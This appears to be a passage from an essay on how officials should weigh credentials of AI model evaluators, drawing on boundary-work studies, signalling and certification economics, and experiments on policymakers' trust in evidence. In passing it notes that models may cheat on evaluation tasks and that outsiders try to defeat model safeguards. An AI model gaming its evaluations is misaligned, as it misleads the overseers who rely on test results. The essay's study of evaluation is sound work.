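Insiders may also change who counts as an expert when it suits them. *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (Tao and Varshney, 2021) describes a study of nanotechnology in which the founding communities widened the definition of the field to attract members. Entrepreneurs, service providers and university scientists then joined to share in the money and status. Once these newcomers threatened the founders' identity and resources, the founders narrowed the definition and policed membership. Companies that now welcome new kinds of AI evaluator could likewise restrict who qualifies if places or funding became scarce.

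Some organisations bring scientists and officials together and are separately accountable to each group. The political scientist David Guston called them boundary organisations and developed the idea in *Between Politics and Science* (Guston, 2000). Lemos and Kirchhoff, in *Boundary Organizations*, say they aim to connect science with decisions while keeping politicians from distorting the science and scientists from dominating the policy.

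The Health Effects Institute, which EPA and the car industry set up in 1980 to study vehicle emissions, fits Guston's description. Both sides paid for it, and a system of panels and reviews kept its research at a distance from both. After problems emerged in an EPA consultant's research on carbon monoxide, the agency asked the institute for a new study. The institute ran it at several centres, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in 1989, and no political fight followed. The use of several centres and independent review are good reasons to trust the new result more than the discredited work, though the lack of controversy doesn't prove it right. In this case, authority and quality probably both increased.

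METR's team inside Anthropic has a contract with the company and publishes reports for everyone else, but no regulator has comparable power over it. By Guston's standard, the team is fully accountable only to Anthropic. Jasanoff's findings suggest a limit on what any such body could settle. Outside panels settled disputes about formaldehyde and dioxin, two well-studied chemicals, when the remaining questions were narrow. Whether a frontier model could automate AI research is a far broader question, so a panel's verdict would depend more on who sat on the panel.

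### AIDS activists in clinical trials

Outsiders occasionally come to be treated as experts. The best-known example is the American AIDS activists who, from the late 1980s, won a say in how researchers tested drugs for the disease. The sociologist Steven Epstein told their story in the paper *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) and the book *Impure Science* (1996).

Researchers wanted tidy trials, so they gave some participants a placebo, prohibited other medicines and admitted only patients who met narrow criteria. People with a fatal disease and few treatments had strong reason to break these rules. Some had their pills analysed to find out whether they were on the placebo, some pooled pills with other participants, and some secretly took other drugs. As a result, a trial that seemed well controlled could still give muddled results. The activists knew this because they knew the patients,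 and many were patients themselves.

In Epstein's account, AIDS activists gained standing partly by learning enough virology and statistics to argue with researchers in the researchers' own terms. They also spoke for the patients, and no trial could run without patients' cooperation. They combined ethical and methodological arguments, saying that admitting more kinds of patients would be fairer and would also produce results that applied to ordinary people. And they took sides in an existing dispute among biostatisticians over whether trials should be tidy or realistic. By the early 1990s, activists sat on committees that planned federally funded trials.

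Parts of the science very likely improved. Participants who accept a trial's rules are less likely to cheat, and a trial with broader entry criteria better represents the people who will eventually take the drug. But the activists also pressed for faster drug approval based on blood markers, chiefly the count of CD4 immune cells. In 1993 the Anglo-French Concorde trial found that giving AZT early raised those counts without improving survival over about three years. Some activists then asked for larger, slower trials. Nobody ran matched trials with and without activists, so the size of their effect is unknown. They helped most where they knew things the researchers didn't, such as what patients did with their pills, but they had no such advantage in judging whether a blood marker predicted survival.

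A division between experts and outsiders remained even after the activists succeeded. Epstein describes tension between activists who had mastered the science and those who had not, as the first group came to resemble the experts they had challenged.

AI evaluation has people in a similar position to those patients. The contributor who distrusts METR's estimates of how long a task takes knows the task because they wrote it. People who use a model every day at work, or who spend their evenings trying to defeat its safeguards, may know things about its behaviour that a six-person team at a company's offices has never seen. Epstein's case supports collecting what these people know much more strongly than it supports letting them decide how to score the results.

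### The line in AI evaluation

Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that AI evaluations borrow their legitimacy from formal standards. They use the US agency NIST's definition of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and usually approved by a recognised body. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, reaches agreement through strict voting procedures and rules for balancing the interests represented. In other technologies, testers check products against a standard after it has been agreed. But AI developers and researchers often release an evaluation before anybody has agreed what it should measure or what counts as passing, and then talk about it as if that agreement existed. Abdu and Jacobs call this the standards metaphor.

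Both government and industry have authority in AI evaluation. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose central work is evaluation. OpenAI describes itself as "leading the way in safety" and cites its work on child protection, bias and elections. People can mistake skill in building a test for knowledge of the subject being tested, much as the physicist John Tyndall tried to use his authority in physics to influence lighthouse policy.

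Abdu and Jacobs also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told a US Senate subcommittee that testing for AI systems was in its infancy compared with testing for aeroplanes and cars, and urged it to fund research on measurement. They read his testimony as a way to delay regulation while putting industry's technical expertise at the centre. It may have had that effect, but what he said about testing was also true. AISI, which has no product to sell, has likewise called the science young.

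Their evidence is public statements by companies and governments. These show that the language of standards is common around AI evaluation, but not that it has changed any official's mind. Admitting more evaluators would not resolve their complaint either. They think part of the problem is that new evaluations appear constantly, with little agreement about which to use, so a company can pick the ones that make it look good. They want standards to come before evaluations, with contributions from experts in each kind of harm and from the people affected. They expect politics to remain even then, because companies have captured standards bodies too.

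Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), trace much of the AI safety community to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and to the study of risks that could end humanity. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. These activities recruit people, teach them a common way of thinking and reward them for it, and the recruits go on to jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations. An official who consults several of these institutions may therefore hear the same outlook more than once and mistake it for independent agreement.

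That outlook affects which dangers evaluators look for. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents that both use the word "safe". The White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights addressed harms in ordinary use, such as discrimination. California's Senate Bill 1047 was mainly about mass casualties and severe financial damage. A model could be safe under either document and unsafe under the other, so an official told that a model passed its safety evaluation needs to know which meaning the evaluators used. The community's origins help explain why it chose its questions, but they aren't evidence that its answers are wrong.

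*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how separating experts from outsiders affects research methods. It reports a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviews with 17 of them. Respondents rated how useful various methods would be for studying four risks, including the erosion of human skills and human extinction. The methods included some with human subjects, such as testing a remedy with users, and some without, such as building an automated benchmark.

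For risks that were both serious and current, sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, rated human-subject methods 0.74 points more useful than the alternatives. Technical researchers' preference for these methods was 0.32 points smaller, at about 0.42. Both groups' preference shrank for risks that were minor or in the future. For risks that were both minor and in the future, the study's estimates add up to a nearly neutral 0.03 for sociotechnical researchers and a 0.29-point preference for the alternatives among technical researchers. These differences are modest, and much milder than the anatomists' contempt for phrenology.

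The interviews suggest that training and status account for some of the difference. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate. Another avoided human studies for fear that colleagues in a theoretical group would dismiss them as "woman" research. A doctoral student whose supervisor cared only about benchmarks planned to slip the human questions into a thesis that looked like ordinary AI research. Money also matters. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under $1,000, while another had to abandon a human study that would have cost $300,000.

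The sample came largely from one conference and the authors' own networks, and the interviewees volunteered, so the people most hostile to human studies may be missing. All the authors do human-subject research. If the preference is real, though, it could lead evaluators to miss harms that benchmarks without human participants can't reveal, such as users relying too much on a system.

### When the experts are right

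A boundary between experts and outsiders can serve somebody's interests and still be in the right place. Gieryn says outright that nobody can accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the Academy's panel of bad faith. The anatomists had reputations and university posts to protect, but they were also right about phrenology. Anyone can find an interest behind any expert, so a politician who dislikes an evaluation can always dismiss it by pointing to the evaluators' interests.

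Combe and the AIDS activists both bypassed established experts, but they responded differently to evidence. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum, a part of the brain, controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. Hamilton found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science rather than an exact one, so precise measurements were irrelevant. The activists made claims that researchers could check, such as that trial participants were taking forbidden drugs, and argued about trial design in terms that statisticians accepted. Someone's willingness to let a test count against them is a better guide to whether they deserve a hearing than whether they are an expert or an outsider.

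Experts can also have good reasons for distrusting a method. In the interviews by Bo and colleagues, a governance researcher who wanted more human evidence for policy still called existing trials of people working with AI "really methodologically poorly designed". A technical researcher who rates such trials poorly may be judging them correctly.

The skills that AI evaluators claim are also real. A novice who mistakes a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it, or who doesn't notice that the model cheated, will get the result wrong.

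Even when a line between experts and outsiders is based on competence, people need a way to find out when it is wrong. Hamilton could measure skulls and publish the results. Independent checks seem to be rarer in AI safety research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external adversarial test of its main claim. This was a small pilot with a single coder, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from zero to 27.8%. Even at the top of that range, nearly three-quarters of papers would lack one, and an official who deferred to the field's insiders would have little chance of learning that an excluded outsider was right.

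## When an evaluator's credential says something about accuracy

Officials often have to choose between evaluators whose work they cannot check. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can make such a choice with good reason without becoming an expert. He distinguishes people who merely have a reputation for expertise from experts, who hold far more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and can work out the answers to new questions about it. Admission by OpenAI or Anthropic improves an evaluator's reputation, but it is evidence of expertise only if the companies tend to admit evaluators who get things right.

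### The evidence open to a novice

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have about rival experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Credentials count as appraisals, because a degree or accreditation records that established experts were satisfied with the holder's competence. A credential therefore depends on the judgment of whoever awards it. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals' real expertise was very doubtful despite their credentials.

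Officials would find it hard to judge evaluators by their arguments instead of their credentials, because much of an expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a novice cannot check. Few legislators can tell whether METR used a good enough scaffold. They may still notice that one evaluator answers every objection while a rival answers none. Goldman accepts this as a modest sign of greater expertise, though skilled debaters can fake it. But critics can only object to evidence they have seen, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for METR's November conclusions.

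Counting how many experts agree can mislead a novice. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement is worthless as evidence because they would agree even if the guru were wrong. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. The same holds for credentials. If a government accredited every evaluator that OpenAI had already admitted, without further checks, officials would learn nothing new from the accreditation.

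Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle does not hold in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Experts who follow another expert may have chosen whom to follow carefully. If a government read METR's past work closely before endorsing METR, the endorsement would give officials some new evidence, even if the government never tested a model itself.

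Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have sponsored research on more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove bias, but a novice with little other evidence should take it into account.

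Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Almost nobody can now work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see who was right. Some claims about AI models can also be checked later. If an evaluator says a model's safeguards are strong and users break them within a week of release, officials will find out. But they may never find out whether an evaluator was right that a model posed little risk of catastrophe, because even a model with a 1% chance of causing one probably won't. Warnings are also hard to check, because if the company fixes the problem, nobody can see whether the warning was correct.

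Officials who lack good track records and cannot follow the arguments will probably lean on credentials.

### What admission tells an official

Employers face a similar problem when they hire strangers. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained how a qualification can help even if earning it teaches nothing useful. In the version in Spence's *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, employers see how much education people have but not how productive they are. Each year of education takes more money and effort for one group than for another. If productive people need less of both, an employer can set a requirement that they think worth meeting and others do not.

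Suppose admission is worth $1 million to an evaluator in contracts and influence, and applicants must find flaws planted in a practice model. A skilled team spends $300,000 preparing. An unskilled team would have to spend $1.5 million on hiring and training, so it doesn't apply. Admission is then good evidence of skill. Now suppose applicants instead need a secure office, which costs each of them $300,000. Both teams apply and get in. The skilled team has spent as much as before, but its credential now shows only that it has a secure office.

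Real entry requirements rarely separate good evaluators from bad ones so neatly. A formula covers the cases in between:

P(good | admitted) = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

The left side is the probability that an admitted evaluator is good. On the right, q is the share of candidates who are good evaluators, a is the rate at which good candidates get in, and b is the rate at which bad ones do. "Good" means accurate on the question at hand. An evaluator may be good at testing for biological risks but bad at testing whether a model lies.

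If 50 of 100 evaluators are good, q is 0.5. With a at 0.4 and b at 0.1, the company admits 20 of the good evaluators and 5 of the bad ones. An official who knows only that an evaluator is on the list should put the chance that it is good at 20 in 25, or 0.8. If the company admits good and bad evaluators at the same rate, the chance stays at 0.5, however few it admits.

| Entry rule | Good admitted (a) | Bad admitted (b) | Chance that an admitted evaluator is good | Chance that an excluded evaluator is good |
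|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours accurate evaluators | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| Strict, but unrelated to accuracy | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Very strict, and slightly related to accuracy | 4% | 2% | 67% | 49% |
| Favours inaccurate evaluators | 10% | 40% | 20% | 60% |

How strongly a credential indicates accuracy depends on the ratio of a to b, so a stricter rule doesn't necessarily give the official better evidence. The rule that admits 4% of good evaluators and 2% of bad ones is much harder to pass than the one in the top row, but passing it is weaker evidence that an evaluator is good. Exclusion is also weak evidence that an evaluator is bad. Even the rule in the top row excludes 30 of the 50 good evaluators. An official who listened only to the admitted evaluators would hear from a better group on average but miss most of the good ones.

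A credential's usefulness also depends on the share of evaluators who are good. If one in ten were good, the top rule would raise the chance that a credentialed evaluator is good to just 31%. If nine in ten were good, an official could trust most evaluators without any credential.

A list of admitted evaluators isn't enough to determine a and b, because it doesn't show whom the company turned away or how accurate they were. The stated requirements give some clues. OpenAI's security and confidentiality checks are weak evidence of accuracy, since careless evaluators can also keep secrets. Excluding people with conflicts of interest should favor accurate evaluators somewhat, and Anthropic's requirement for testing expertise probably makes a larger than b.

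Spence's employers wanted productive workers and lost money if they hired badly. A developer choosing an evaluator may similarly want an accurate one, because it would rather hear about a dangerous flaw before release than after, but it may also prefer one who is quick, agreeable and unlikely to publish anything embarrassing. If that preference dominated, b could exceed a, as in the bottom row, in which case officials should trust an evaluator less for having been admitted.

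The formula describes an official who can judge an evaluator only by its credential. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) studies a market where some firms also have direct but imperfect information about job applicants. A government tester at AISI who reads METR's methods is like one of these firms and needs the credential less than a legislator does.

### The cost of trusting a clean report too much

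Excess trust is how much more confident an official is in an evaluator's result than the evaluator's actual accuracy justifies.

Suppose 20% of models have a serious flaw, and an evaluator catches 60% of the flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound models. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are flawed. The evaluator catches 120 of these and misses 80. It raises a false alarm on 80 of the 800 sound models and clears the other 720. It therefore issues 800 clean reports, of which 80 are wrong, so a model with a clean report still has a 10% chance of a serious flaw.

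An official who believes that the evaluator catches 90% of flaws expects it to miss only 20 and to issue 740 clean reports. The official therefore puts the chance of a flaw after a clean report at 20 in 740, or 2.7%, which makes the excess trust 7.3 percentage points. The official thinks a clean report has cut the risk by more than four-fifths, when it has only halved it.

Misreading a credential can produce this mistake. Suppose good evaluators catch 90% of flaws, bad ones catch 30%, and both raise false alarms 10% of the time. If half of all evaluators are good and the entry rule is unrelated to accuracy, admitted evaluators catch 60% of flaws on average, and a clean report leaves the 10% risk. An official who takes admission as proof of quality assumes a catch rate of 90% and puts the remaining risk at 2.7%. If the company had used the entry rule that admits 40% of good evaluators and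 10% of bad ones, the average catch rate would be 78% and the remaining risk 5.8%. The credential would then be evidence of accuracy, but weaker evidence than the official assumes.

Excess trust in an evaluator does harm only when it changes the official's decision. Suppose a further check costs $1 million and is certain to find any serious flaw, and that an undiscovered flaw causes $20 million of damage on average. If the true risk of a flaw after a clean report is 10%, the check prevents $2 million of expected damage and is worth buying. An official who trusts the evaluator too much and puts the risk at 2.7% expects the check to prevent only $540,000 of damage, so the official skips it and loses $1 million on average for each clean report. If the check cost $3 million, the official would be right to skip it at either risk, and the excess trust would cost nothing.

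Officials can also trust an evaluator too little. Suppose a university group that catches 90% of flaws clears a model, but an official ignores the report because no company has admitted the group. The official still puts the risk at 20% when it is really 2.7%, and may then delay a useful model or pay for an unnecessary check.

### Leland on standards set by a profession

Limiting entry might also change who does the work. Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, examined whether a minimum standard could fix a market in which sellers know their own quality and buyers do not. The blog Healthcare Economist describes the model this way: all sellers charge the same price, which reflects average quality, and better sellers have more to gain from doing something else.

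Suppose five evaluators produce reports worth $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 to a buyer, and each could earn 65% of that amount in other work. A buyer who cannot tell them apart offers the average, $60,000. The best evaluator can earn $65,000 elsewhere and leaves. The average drops to $50,000, so the next best, who can earn $52,000 elsewhere, also leaves. The other three stay and charge $40,000 each.

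If a licensing body then bars the weakest evaluator, buyers will pay an average of $70,000 for the other four, which is enough to bring the best two back. The total benefit (the value of the reports minus what the evaluators could have earned elsewhere) rises from $42,000 to $98,000. But if the body raises its standard until only the best evaluator qualifies, the benefit falls to $35,000, less than the $42,000 with no standard.

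The right standard in this example is low. Leland found that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Members who already qualify can charge more when fewer people compete with them, and they don't bear the losses of customers who go without. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger confirmed that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable. Leland had concluded that some licensing always helps, assuming that better suppliers have more to gain elsewhere. Metzger showed that this conclusion fails if they have less to gain. For AI evaluators, Leland's assumption looks right, since a researcher who is good at finding flaws could presumably take a well-paid job at an AI company.

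Other parts of the model fit AI evaluation badly. Officials who rely on a report usually don't buy it, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, so no common price drives good evaluators away. Evaluators may not know their own quality, because nobody tells them which flaws they missed. Leland's licensing body has to measure quality before it can set a minimum, and the known entry checks for embedded evaluators mostly measure other things.

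The biggest difference is who sets the standard. In Leland's model, the profession sets it and gains from scarcity. Access to the leading closed models depends mainly on the companies being evaluated, which have no reason to raise evaluators' incomes. A company might set the standard too high in order to save staff time, or too low in order to avoid awkward findings. It could also do both by requiring strict security but little skill. Leland's warning would apply more directly if established evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research wrote the entry rules themselves.

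According to Healthcare Economist, Leland acknowledged that certification would probably be better than licensing. Certification shows buyers who has met a standard but lets them hire someone who hasn't, while licensing bars anyone without a licence from doing the work. Access to an unreleased model works like a licence, even when people describe it as a mark of quality, because an evaluator without it cannot test the model.

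*Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation* (Evans and Guinnane, 2005) describes two views of professional standards among economists. Perhaps most see them as a way to raise the profession's income at its customers' expense. Others think minimum standards make customers more willing to buy, because they run less risk of hiring someone incompetent or dishonest. Incomes have historically risen when licensing began, but Evans and Guinnane point out that both views predict this. Evidence that officials listen more to accredited evaluators would also fit both views.

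Evans and Guinnane also test a common complaint from established groups, that careless outsiders damage everyone's reputation. German credit cooperatives made this complaint about each other in the nineteenth century, and continued to after an 1889 law required them all to have regular audits. In the model, if customers can tell two groups apart and the groups' costs of doing good work are unrelated, one group's failures don't change what customers believe about the other. By that logic, METR could protect its name by making clear which reports are its own, without keeping other evaluators out.

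### Lizzeri on how little a monopoly certifier reveals

Even a perfectly accurate evaluator may reveal very little of what it knows. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a seller who knows the quality of a product, buyers who do not, and a certifier who can find it out. The certifier publicly commits to a fee and a rule for what it will reveal. In frontier AI, the seller would be a developer, the certifier would be the only evaluator with access, and the buyers would be the officials and customers who must decide whether the model is safe enough.

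Lizzeri found that, in a range of such markets, a certifier without competitors makes the most money by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. Suppose products' values are spread evenly from $0 to $100. The certifier charges just under $50 and gives an identical certificate to everyone who pays. Certified products sell for their average value of about $50, which covers the fee. Buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, so every seller pays. The certifier gets nearly all of the sale price, and buyers know no more than they did before. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) works through a similar case and calls the certification "purely rent-extracting". If some products were worse than useless, the certifier would screen them out, because certified products would then be worth more on average.

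Revealing the exact values would be less profitable, because sellers of poor products would not pay to expose them. With a single fee, the certifier would earn the most by charging $25 and certifying the top half of products. Products without a certificate would sell for $25 on average, so a product worth $50 would gain just enough from certification to cover the fee. The certifier would collect $12.50 per seller in the market instead of nearly $50. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that the single fee causes the secrecy. A certifier that could charge more for better certificates could reveal everything and still earn as much as it would through secrecy.

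*Coarse Grades* compares two American energy labels that show the same contrast between a pass mark and a measurement. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the product's energy use and the expected cost of that energy. A pass mark has an advantage when testing is voluntary, because a company that would refuse a test exposing every weakness may agree to one with a simple result.

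*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) reaches a similar result without assuming a monopoly. When sellers choose the test, simple pass-or-fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to this case, because they choose their evaluators and have a say in what those evaluators examine.

Lizzeri's explanation assumes a certifier that wants to maximise its fees, which describes METR and Transluce poorly. Both publish much more than a pass-or-fail result. When readers do get only a conclusion, as they largely did from METR in November, the developer's control over confidential information explains this better than the evaluator's desire for fees.

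Lizzeri's buyers also draw the right conclusion when a certificate is missing. If officials did the same, developers would have a strong reason to seek outside evaluation. The developer with the safest model would publish its results first, the next safest would follow so as not to look worse, and eventually only the developer with the most dangerous model would withhold its results. According to *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin's 2010 survey of the economics of the subject, this process fails when buyers don't notice that information is missing or don't understand what they receive. It also requires quality to vary along one well-defined scale, which officials don't have when they compare a model that is good at cyberattacks with one that deceives its users.

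Buyers' attitudes to risk also affect disclosure. Quesada and Peyrache, in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, link the lack of disclosure to buyers who care only about average value. An official worried about a rare catastrophe also cares about the worst cases, and would pay for information about them.

Lizzeri treats quality as fixed, but a developer can make its model safer before release. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) notes that when sellers can invest in quality, a certifier has to reveal something to give them a reason to invest. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier then leads sellers to offer better products, though not as good as they would offer if buyers knew everything. A sole evaluator could therefore lead developers to make safer models, but give them less reason to improve than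 full publication would.

The assumption that the seller already knows the product's quality fits worst. OpenAI doesn't know every dangerous thing its models can do, and finding out is a large part of an evaluator's job. Celik and Strausz distinguish between getting sellers to reveal what they already know and running tests that produce new information. In their model, a monopolist certifier gets sellers to reveal everything they know but restricts testing, even though tests cost it nothing. Better tests for weak products would tempt sellers of strong ones to pose as weak, because a strong product is more likely to get a good result. To prevent that, the certifier would have to leave those sellers more of the profit, so it offers fewer tests. In one of their worked cases it offers none.

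A non-profit evaluator does not have that motive, but the distinction is still useful. An evaluator who mainly confirms a company's account of itself may satisfy officials without finding flaws the company missed. Celik and Strausz suggest that regulators should encourage certifiers to gather new information rather than get better at extracting what sellers know.

Lizzeri's paper points to competition as the remedy, because rival certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Dranove and Jin are more doubtful, because a seller with several certifiers to choose from can shop around and publicise only the best result. The published ratings may then be too favourable even if every certifier is unbiased. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) studies sellers who try a demanding certifier first and turn to an easier one after an undisclosed rejection. OpenAI named its four embedded assessors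 before they had reported any findings, which makes it harder to drop one quietly.

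## What makes officials trust evidence

Officials may judge an evaluation by who ran it, how they ran it or what they found. Researchers have tested the effect of all three with other kinds of evidence, usually by showing officials versions of a report that differ in a few details. A respected name can make officials rate the same text as far more credible, but it is much less clear that the name changes their decisions.

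### The name on the report

Doberstein (2017), in *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, tested whether an author's name affects how credible policy analysts find research. The analysts worked for the government of British Columbia, and their work included briefing senior officials and elected politicians. They read excerpts of research by universities, think tanks and advocacy groups on the minimum wage and on income splitting, which lets couples share income to lower their tax. They rated each excerpt in one of four categories, from "very credible" to "not credible at all". Half of the analysts saw the real authors, while the other half saw the same text with the authors randomly switched.

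Analysts who knew that one excerpt came from the Fraser Institute, a right-wing think tank, gave it the lowest average rating of all the excerpts on the minimum wage. When other analysts believed that University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300%, as Doberstein reports in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*. Analysts rated a University of Toronto paper very highly when they knew its source, but the odds of a higher rating fell by 68% when analysts thought it came from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-of-centre think tank.

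Changes in odds look bigger than the corresponding changes in probability. If an analyst has a 50% chance of calling an excerpt at least somewhat credible, the odds are 1 to 1. A 300% increase raises the odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A 68% decrease lowers them to 0.32 to 1, or about 24%. Those are still large differences when only the name changes. But the 50% is hypothetical, and Doberstein chose these two excerpts as illustrations, so they may overstate the usual effect.

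Doberstein then repeated the experiment in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland and found the same pattern (*The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research*, 2017). Across the four provinces, 701 analysts took part (Doberstein, *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, 2016). Academics gained credibility from their affiliation, while think tanks and advocacy groups lost it.

The analysts may have behaved sensibly, because an excerpt leaves out most of the data and methods, and the author's name is some evidence about what is missing. Doberstein thinks officials are right to be wary of organisations whose findings always match their ideology, but suspects they don't scrutinise academics enough. Academics have biases too, and can leave awkward results unpublished. The experiments can't show whether analysts relied on the names too much, because that depends on how much more accurate the university research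 was. The value of an AI evaluator's credential likewise depends on how accurate its holders are.

Officials also respond to who promotes the evidence, even when that reveals almost nothing about its quality. Hawkins's *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge* describes a trial with more than 2,000 Peruvian government officials, which promoted a website summarising over 400 studies of development programmes. Officials favoured messages from American students over those from Peruvian students by wide margins, although the studies were the same. Telling officials that other people were interested had no effect. The trial measured interest in the research rather than belief in it, but officials have to open a report before its methods can persuade them.

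### What moves a recommendation

Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) studied findings and methods instead of names in *What policymakers want*. In November 2025 they surveyed 1,713 people in American city and county governments. Each participant saw tables comparing two imaginary programmes for housing, criminal justice or employee wellbeing, then said which, if either, they would recommend. The tables covered 15 features, including the size of the effect, the cost and how the programme had been evaluated. The researchers set each feature at random so they could estimate how much it changed the chance of a recommendation.

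| Change in the description | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| A large effect instead of none | 28 percentage points |
| Favourable local politics instead of unfavourable | 8.9 points |
| Low cost instead of high | 5.7 points |
| A programme that suits existing processes instead of one that doesn't | 5.4 points |
| A statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 points |
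| A sample of 5,000 people instead of 20 | 3.2 points |
| A randomised experiment instead of focus groups | 2.2 points, not statistically significant |

The most worrying result is in the last row, where the officials gave a large effect about the same weight whether it came from a randomised experiment or a focus group. A randomised experiment assigns people to a programme by chance, so a difference in results probably comes from the programme, whereas a focus group only reveals what a few people say about it.

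Officials also rated a programme with a large effect as more rigorously tested than an otherwise identical one with no effect, by about a third of a standard deviation. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect. Officials were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect if the table gave the effect as a percentage change instead of a change in percentage points. For example, a rise from 4% to 6% is a 50% increase but a change of only 2 percentage points.

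If officials read AI evaluations in the same way, they may think a report that a model broke into a simulated network rests on better measurement than a report that it failed, even when the same people ran the same test. When evaluators report no danger, officials would also be unlikely to ask how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities.

The participants were unusual in some ways. The researchers emailed 227,721 local government employees, and 0.7% took part. About 72% of the participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, only 2.5% held elected office, and many were frontline staff. They also had nothing at stake, since the programmes were imaginary.

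Together, the Canadian and American experiments suggest that officials may notice who wrote a report and what it found well before they consider its methods. If so, a restriction that made an evaluator seem more prestigious could raise officials' trust, but a better method would raise it little if the main finding stayed the same.

Nobody can combine the two sets of results into a single estimate. None of the 15 features in the American tables was the researcher's name, so a famous name might have made no difference to the Americans' recommendations. Doberstein, in turn, didn't vary the methods. He asked whether a text was credible, while Spohn and colleagues asked officials to recommend a programme. The Canadians also analysed policy for a living, unlike many of the Americans. The ratio of a 300% change in odds to a change of 2.2 percentage points therefore doesn't show how much more a name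 matters than a method.

### Officials who notice quality

Other experiments suggest that officials are more careful. Daniel Bergan and three colleagues describe one in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*. They gave 232 elected local officials in the United States strong or weak evidence about policies such as rent control and cash assistance. Strong evidence, from several studies with large samples, raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence, from a single small study or an anecdote, barely changed it.

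This is good evidence that officials don't treat all research alike. But the two kinds of message also differed in their sources. For cash assistance, the strong message drew on scholarly reviews, while the weak one cited a local news story about a programme in Birmingham, Alabama. Some officials may have responded to the scholarly source rather than to the sample size.

*Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers* (Nakajima, 2021) helps explain why a study's method affects officials' trust in some experiments and not in others. Officials in American state and local education agencies chose between pairs of studies on charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. They preferred studies with more students, more sites and a setting like their own, but did not favor studies that used admission lotteries, which amount to an experiment, over studies that only observed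 who attended.

Nakajima then asked the officials to predict how charter schools would affect maths scores in a particular city. Some then saw researchers' estimates, others saw fellow officials' predictions, and all of them predicted again. Officials revised their predictions more towards the researchers' estimates than towards their colleagues' predictions. The change was large and lasting only when they had also read a short, accessible explanation of how the researchers got their estimate. Six weeks later, the average official gave the research nearly 20% of the weight and their own earlier belief the rest. An official who had expected a gain of 10 points and then read a research estimate of 20 would then predict about 12.

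Spohn and colleagues gave the evaluation method one line in a crowded table, whereas Nakajima explained it in plain words. Officials may be able to use information about method if someone explains why it matters. Someone evaluating an AI model could likewise add a paragraph on how the model's cheating affected its score, at almost no cost. The gain in trust would then come from something officials could examine, and wouldn't require restricting who may evaluate models.

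An expert's endorsement can also outweigh a study's findings. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) surveyed 172 government officials and staff of international organisations, mostly at workshops on evaluating programmes. Each chose between pairs of imaginary programmes to raise school enrolment. Government officials would accept a 5.4-point smaller effect on enrolment if a local expert recommended the programme. For comparison, the median effect of cash programmes for families was 5.1 points in another collection of studies. The 5.4-point estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10% level.

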